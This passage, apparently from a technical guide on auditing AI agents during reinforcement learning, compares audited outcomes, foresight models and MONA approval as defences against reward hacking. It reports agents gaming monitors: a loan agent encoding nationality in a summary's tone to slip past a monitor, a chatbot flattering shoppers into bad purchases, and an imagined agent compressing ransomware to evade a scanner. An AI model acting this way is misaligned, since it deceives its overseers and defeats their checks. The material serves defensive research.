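$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labeled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this formula closely. Doubling the labels from 2,000 to 4,000 raises $\log M$ from 7.6 to 8.3, which raises the ceiling by only about 4 percent. An audit of a whole episode is a different kind of label, so the exact figures don't carry over. But the theorem covers only labels chosen in advance, which is a reason to save some of the budget for behavior that appears during training.

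All these studies of learned rewards used the same standard to label the data and to judge the final result. Gao and colleagues note that their setup therefore can't capture errors in the labels. An exploit that auditors systematically miss would do damage beyond what these studies measured.

### Monitors lose accuracy too

Wong and colleagues found that an agent can learn to exploit the systematic flaws of a monitor whose verdicts affect the agent's reward. Besides the coding and biography tasks described earlier, they trained a model to answer patients' questions, and it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.

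Better monitors reduced exploitation in the medical and biography tasks. The conference abstract by Wong and colleagues reports a drop from 70–100 percent across runs to 0, but the fuller results from November 2026 are more mixed. In the medical task, a probe and an AI judge each reduced exploitation to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, a more capable and more sensitive judge suppressed it fully, but the best probe setup reduced it by only 9 percentage points. The researchers say no method removed exploitation completely without reducing performance somewhat.

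Keeping a second AI auditor in reserve may not help much. In three of the coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. A developer should therefore remeasure every auditor's recall as training proceeds, including auditors not used to train the agent.

### Check an update before accepting it

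A different safeguard tests what the agent would learn from a new experience before letting it learn. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose this procedure for agents that learn action values:

1. Make two copies of the agent. Train one with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of steps.
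2. Score both copies with the reward and value estimates the agent had before the update.
3. Keep the experience only if the copy that used it scores at least as high as the other.

Suppose the estimates are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ about a copy's true return. The two scores can then be off by $\epsilon$ in opposite directions, so accepting an experience can leave the agent at most $2\epsilon$ worse off than rejecting it. The researchers also limit the size of $\epsilon$:

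$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\,\epsilon_Q$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps simulated when scoring, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors in the reward and value estimates. This second formula assumes the simulation is accurate.

If the estimates are within 5 percentage points of the true success rate, one accepted update can lower that rate by at most 10 points. The guarantee covers each update separately, so small losses could add up. It is also not useful for a model with a lot of leakage. In the earlier case where auditors caught only 20 percent of an exploit, the setup action had a predicted value of 0.74 and a true value of 0.1, an error of 0.64. That makes $2\epsilon$ at least 1.28, which is larger than the range from 0 to 1.

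In tests on four small gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. Freezing the reward model, with no check, was enough in five of the seven tasks. In the other two it could fail badly, and in one run the predicted return rose far above any achievable return while true performance collapsed.

The check needs initial data without exploits. When the researchers left this data out, the check did no better than ordinary training. They also acknowledge that the check can let harmful updates through if the exploit already has a high estimated value. Audits could supply the clean data and show whether the estimates are still accurate. Training two copies of a large language model for every suspicious episode would probably take too much compute, but a developer could run the comparison once for each refitted foresight model and score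 the copies with fresh audits.

### What 150 fresh audits can find

By the earlier calculation for a clean audit, $n$ random audits with recall $r$ will find at least one instance of an exploit present in a share $p$ of episodes with probability

$$1-(1-rp)^n$$

For 150 audits with 80 percent recall and an exploit in 2 percent of episodes, this is $1-0.984^{150}$, or about 91 percent. The chance falls quickly if the exploit is rarer or harder to recognize:

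| Share of episodes with the exploit | Chance of finding it at 80% recall | At 40% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 2% | 91% | 70% |
| 1% | 70% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 45% | 26% |

Veterinarians use similar calculations to detect disease with imperfect tests. *Assessing the value of PCR assays in oral fluid samples*, a paper on pig disease surveillance, uses a 95 percent chance of detection when 2 percent of premises are infected. An audit with 80 percent recall would need 186 episodes to have the same chance of detecting hacking that occurs in 2 percent of episodes.

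Since auditors also reject some true successes, a second reviewer should confirm a suspected exploit before the developer changes the training.

How often to audit depends on how fast an exploit can spread. In the earlier growth example, the exploit's odds of appearing in an episode rose by a factor of 1.65 per round of training. If auditors miss an exploit at 2 percent of episodes, it will be in about 5 percent two rounds later and 20 percent five rounds later. An audit at that point would almost certainly find it, but the agent would have practiced it for five more rounds.

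### A re-audit schedule

At $100 per audit, 150 audits at each of ten checkpoints cost $150,000, three quarters of the $200,000 budget in the earlier example. The developer should set this money aside before training starts, then do the following at each checkpoint:

1. **Draw a fresh random sample.** Choose 150 episodes that the agent has produced since the last checkpoint, and audit them in the same way as the pilot sample.
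2. **Recalculate audit recall.** Repeat the earlier test with known false passes, including recently confirmed ones, for each kind of exploit. Have a new reviewer spend much longer on a few of the random passes to look for exploits that nobody has recognized yet.
3. **Test the current foresight model.** Compare its predictions with the audited outcomes before using the new audits for fitting. With 150 audits and a success rate of 60 percent, the audited average has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a predicted average of 75 percent would be clearly too high.
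4. **Refit the model.** Add the new audits to the old ones, with the correction for each episode's audit probability.
5. **Continue, pause or stop.** Apply a rule written down before training.

The refit in step 4 needs some care with old labels because the value of an early action depends on what the agent does next. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, and so update their value model with recent episodes. If the agent has become better at finishing honest work, old failures make the honest action look worse than it now is. Wolf and colleagues' reward models avoided this problem because they scored finished answers, whose quality doesn't depend on later actions. One compromise is to keep all the old audits but give recent ones more weight.

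The same paper gives rare outcomes more weight, because recent episodes of an easy task may be almost all successes. If the agent solves a task 90 percent of the time, this weighting would lower the average label to 0.5. That can help a model tell good steps from bad ones, but a foresight model meant to predict the chance of success would then need recalibrating.

A reasonable rule for step 5 is to pause training if the average prediction exceeds audited success by more than three standard errors, if a second reviewer confirms a new exploit, or if recall for a known exploit falls below the break-even level calculated earlier. The developer then searches older episodes for the exploit, returns to the last checkpoint before the exploit became common, and refits the model before resuming. If audited success does not improve after two refits in a row, the developer should stop optimizing against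 the model. Small gains are hard to detect with only 150 audits per checkpoint, so the developer may want a larger sample before deciding to stop.

### Warning signs between audits

Some signs are visible in the training logs, and others appear as soon as reviewers begin a new batch:

- Predicted value rises while audited success stays flat or falls, as in Choudhury's experiment.
- The automated pass rate rises faster than audited success, so a growing share of passes are false.
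- Predictions exceed what the agent could plausibly achieve, such as near-certain success on tasks it has rarely solved honestly.
- One action, phrase or file change suddenly becomes common. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the chatbot kept apologizing until training collapsed.
- More of the agent's episodes involve situations that have few audits.
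- Reviewers leave more episodes undecided, or disagree with each other more often.

If auditors don't recognize an exploit, audited success will rise along with predicted value and the first two signs won't appear. A sudden jump in audited success on hard tasks is therefore also worth investigating.

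## Decide whether to use realized outcomes at all

The methods so far base approval of an agent's actions on what those actions led to. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, think the overseer should instead judge how useful an action looks for the future and never check what happened afterward. They rule out "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes" in their blog post. A foresight model fitted to audited outcomes produces such rewards.

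One argument against using realized outcomes is that an overseer who only predicts won't reward a plan that works for reasons they don't understand. If approval also depends on outcomes, the agent earns it for any step that tends to come before a recorded success, including steps toward an exploit that auditors missed.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined agent that earns money by using a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A scanner checks all outgoing code, but under ordinary reinforcement learning the agent could learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who only predicts has no reason to prefer compressed code, even if they have never thought of this trick, so a MONA agent would not learn it. With audited outcomes, whether the agent learns it depends on what the audit checks. If reviewers check only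 that the money arrived and the scanner raised no alarm, they will record these episodes as successes, and the foresight model will learn to value compression.

### Six ways to construct approval

The MONA paper lists six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them do so. This is very restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.
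2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. Judging a plan is easier than devising one, so the agent can learn more. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. The predictor may foresee that an exploit will earn a high reward and rate it highly, without telling the overseer that it is an exploit.
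4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator or the real environment, and the resulting reward determines the approval. The agent can gain by nudging the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the consequences determine the approval. The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
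6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer computes the approval from the final reward, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA then has no benefit.

Audited-outcome labels combine two of these. When the foresight model scores an action, nobody has seen the action's consequences yet, so the model acts as a stronger predictor, like the market or the research team. But its training data are real episodes that the agent itself completed, so the incentives it gives the agent are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with a better reward. The reward is better because exploits that auditors recognize earn nothing. The model's values also stay fixed between refits, so a newly discovered trick doesn't immediately earn more approval.

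Repeated refitting weakens that second protection. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value function of an existing policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much expected reward as that policy. Each refit measures the newer agent, so training can improve on it in the same way. In standard reinforcement learning theory, repeating this step with exact values eventually produces the best policy for the underlying reward.

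For example, suppose auditors never recognize a certain exploit, and the agent uses it only 5 percent of the time after taking the action that sets it up. The foresight model gives the setup action little credit but gives the exploit a high value. After one round of training, the agent uses the exploit whenever it can. In the next batch of episodes, the setup action usually ends in a recorded success, so the refitted model rewards the setup action too. Refitting on the re-audit schedule described earlier therefore corrects the model's mistakes, but also lets the agent learn longer versions of any exploit that auditors miss.

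### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval on invented loan applications, which listed details such as income, expenses and occupation. The correct answer was to accept applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, but the researchers reversed 30 percent of the answers at random. They then made every applicant with the answer "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. An agent could therefore be right 70 percent of the time by comparing income with expenses, or every time by using nationality. The researchers wanted an agent that ignored nationality, even though it would be right less often.

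The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, summarized the application, then made a decision from the summary alone. A separate copy of the model, the monitor, penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored well above the 70 percent level, while the monitor penalized almost nothing.

The agent had hidden the nationality in the summary's tone. One summary described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Under MONA, with the monitor's rating as the only reward for the summary, the agent scored about 70 percent, and changing the nationality made no difference.

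The researchers then made approval depend on an outcome. They gave each summary to a frozen model, meaning one that training did not change, and approved the summary if that model made the correct loan decision. Because another model made the decision, the agent could not coordinate with its own later step. But the agent still learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model reacted to the tone. As before, changing the nationality changed the results, even though the researchers were still training the agent with MONA.

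This is good evidence that outcome-based approval can bring back multi-step exploits. However, the outcome was agreement with answers that the researchers had deliberately biased, and nobody audited it. The experiment doesn't show how much exploitation a careful audit would have prevented.

### What an audit would have caught

A reviewer who checked only the final decisions would have missed the exploit, because those decisions matched the official answers more often than honest ones could. A foresight model fitted to audits of this kind would assign a value of nearly 1 to a slanted summary and 0.7 to a neutral one.

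Reading the summaries would have helped only a little, because each statement about the teacher is defensible and the bias becomes clear only when the two versions are side by side. Having another model decode the summaries would also become less reliable over time. Late in ordinary training, the agent's own decisions earned much more than a frozen model's decisions from the same summaries, which suggests the agent had developed signals the frozen model couldn't fully read.

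Changing the nationality and rerunning both steps would have revealed the problem. Farquhar and colleagues used this test to measure the exploit, and an auditor could use it to label episodes. If every decision that depends on nationality counts as a false pass, the earlier break-even formula gives $1-0.7/1=0.3$, so auditors would have to catch more than 30 percent of these false passes for the neutral summary to score higher.

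A model can also change its decision by chance when run twice on the same input, so one changed decision proves little. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore ran many pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute. They counted the pairs in which the decision changed and tested whether the changes favored one version more than the other. In one test, adding a sentence about religion to loan applications made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications. The model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of responses where the decision changed.

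The reported significance level implies that a test needs roughly 400 pairs to have a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect this small at the usual 5 percent level. Testing the agent in the loan experiment would take far fewer pairs, because nationality determined most of its decisions.

An auditor also has to know which attribute to change. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 inputs per task and propose attributes that might matter. Other models then rewrote the inputs to strengthen or remove each attribute. The researchers discarded attributes that the tested model often cited openly, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of attributes tested. Across seven models and three tasks, they found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as effects of attributes nobody had proposed, such as Spanish fluency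 and formal writing.

The same approach could work for a coding agent. An auditor could change the expected values in the visible tests and run the agent again to see whether its code follows the altered tests or the task description. But rerunning a long episode takes as much computing time as the original, and this check can't reveal an exploit that depends on something the auditor didn't think to change.

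### Predictions can be wrong or flattered

Relying on expert judgment instead of outcomes is also risky, because experts can be badly wrong about what will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with research ideas about language models. Experts had already rated ideas written by people and by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to other experts, who carried out the experiments and wrote short papers. Reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing whether a person or the AI had proposed them.

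| Source of ideas | Expected effectiveness before the experiments | Rated effectiveness afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| People | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

Before anyone ran the experiments, reviewers scored the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ideas on a 1-to-10 scale. Afterward, the AI ideas scored lower. That difference was not statistically significant with so few projects, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores was. This happened even though nobody had trained the AI system to please these reviewers. An agent trained on predictions like theirs could do worse, by learning to propose ideas that merely sound effective.

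Finding out each project's real outcome cost nearly $2,900, before computing costs. The average project took 103 hours, for which the researchers paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and about four reviews added $50 each. A developer who needs audits this thorough can afford very few of them.

Training can also teach an agent to flatter its evaluator. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. The shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons. A larger Llama model played the shopper and simulated what happened after the purchase.

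In the main test, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended with a utility of −0.71, compared with 0.18 for the chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome. Evaluators gave the first chatbot a near-maximum satisfaction rating and the second a much lower one, so the first chatbot, which was misleading, looked better to anyone who didn't check the outcome.

Real people had a similar experience. The researchers divided 200 participants between two chatbots, one trained with each kind of feedback:

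| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants couldn't tell the chatbots apart until they learned whether the product met their needs, so their first ratings would have been almost useless as an approval signal.

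Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot can influence a person's expectations but not a simulator that never sees the conversation. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Utility still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

They also calculate how far ahead an evaluator needs to look. If rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step and the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ times the largest possible difference between them. With $\gamma=0.95$ and 50 steps, that is about 7 percent. Without discounting, the formula gives no guarantee, since serious harm could occur just after the evaluator stops looking. An audit at the end of an episode can also miss harm that occurs later.

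Farquhar and colleagues class such flattery as single-step hacking. In future systems much more capable than people, they would counter it with methods other than outcomes, such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too hard for them to judge alone.

Outcomes help when someone can judge them more reliably than the steps that produced them, so the two sets of experiments don't contradict each other. In the shopping task, it was easy to check whether a television had the required resolution, and there was no obvious multi-step exploit. In the loan task, the official outcome rewarded the behavior the researchers wanted to prevent.

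A compromise is to show the overseer only the immediate result of each action. One of the researchers recommended this for agents that use computers, in the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, after a reader asked whether an agent would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. An overseer might approve a click on the wrong link, but would be less likely to do so after seeing the page it opened. The immediate result reveals less about the agent's later behavior than an audited outcome does, so it leaves less room for multi-step exploits.

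### Why not train the agent on the audits directly?

A developer who trusts audited outcomes enough to use them could skip the foresight model and reward the agent for passing the audit, but the agent would then get few rewards. In the earlier example, reviewers audit 2,000 of 100,000 episodes. If each episode has 30 steps, the agent would get 2,000 pass-or-fail rewards for 3 million steps. Each reward would apply to a whole episode, without showing which steps mattered.

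A foresight model fitted to the same audits can score all 3 million steps, as well as steps in later, unaudited episodes. It can also average the corrected labels over similar episodes, which reduces their noise before the agent learns from them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* applied such noisy corrections directly to an agent's reward, and the agent learned less than it did with targeted audits.

The drawback is that the agent can exploit the foresight model's errors, as happened in Choudhury's household tasks. An agent trained directly on audits has no foresight model to exploit, though it can still exploit the auditors' mistakes.

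Direct training is therefore the simpler choice when it's practical to audit most passes. In the number puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues studied, comparing files before and after each episode caught nearly every exploit. There is also less need for a foresight model when episodes have only a few steps, since it's easier to tell which step deserved the credit.

### A small test of learned approval

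The Camera Dropbox extension by Heath is the closest published test of MONA in which approval comes from a model fitted to outcomes. Its best run had an exploit rate of zero, compared with 91.5 percent under ordinary training, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The 91.5 percent figure comes from the long runs, so it doesn't show that an ordinary agent would have found the exploit that quickly. Heath also acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behavior.

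The classifiers also had an advantage that auditors usually lack, because the researcher already knew that the agent could block the camera and could label every instance correctly. A test of audited outcomes would need an exploit that the auditors sometimes miss and enough training for the agent to master the task.

Errors in the approval could also make a longer run less safe. In the same gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues found more reward hacking when the approval had large random errors than when there was no approval. They varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, and without approval it had to optimize further ahead to learn the task. A badly fitted foresight model could therefore be worse than having no foresight model.

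### Conditions that favor each choice

Approval without outcomes makes most sense when an overseer can explain why a good step is good, and when even one undetected exploit could do serious harm. It is also the safer choice if the agent is more capable than its auditors, because nobody can then say how many exploits the audits miss. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of existing systems in 2025 to try better monitoring first, and to reserve MONA for cases where they can't tolerate rare hidden failures. MIRI's 2026 survey has since described exploits that take more steps, which strengthens the case for using MONA sooner.

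Audited outcomes are more suitable when the result is easy to check but the value of each step is hard to predict, as in a long software repair with good hidden tests. Any harm should be reversible, since the audit happens afterward. The auditors' recall should exceed the break-even level for every known exploit, and the developer should be able to run checks that change the suspected cause, like the nationality test.

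A developer who is unsure can keep outcomes out of the approval and use audits only to test the overseer's predictions. Replacing an overseer who predicts badly lets some information about outcomes into the training, but very little. Choosing among four overseers conveys at most two bits, while fitting a model to 2,000 pass-or-fail labels can convey up to 2,000.
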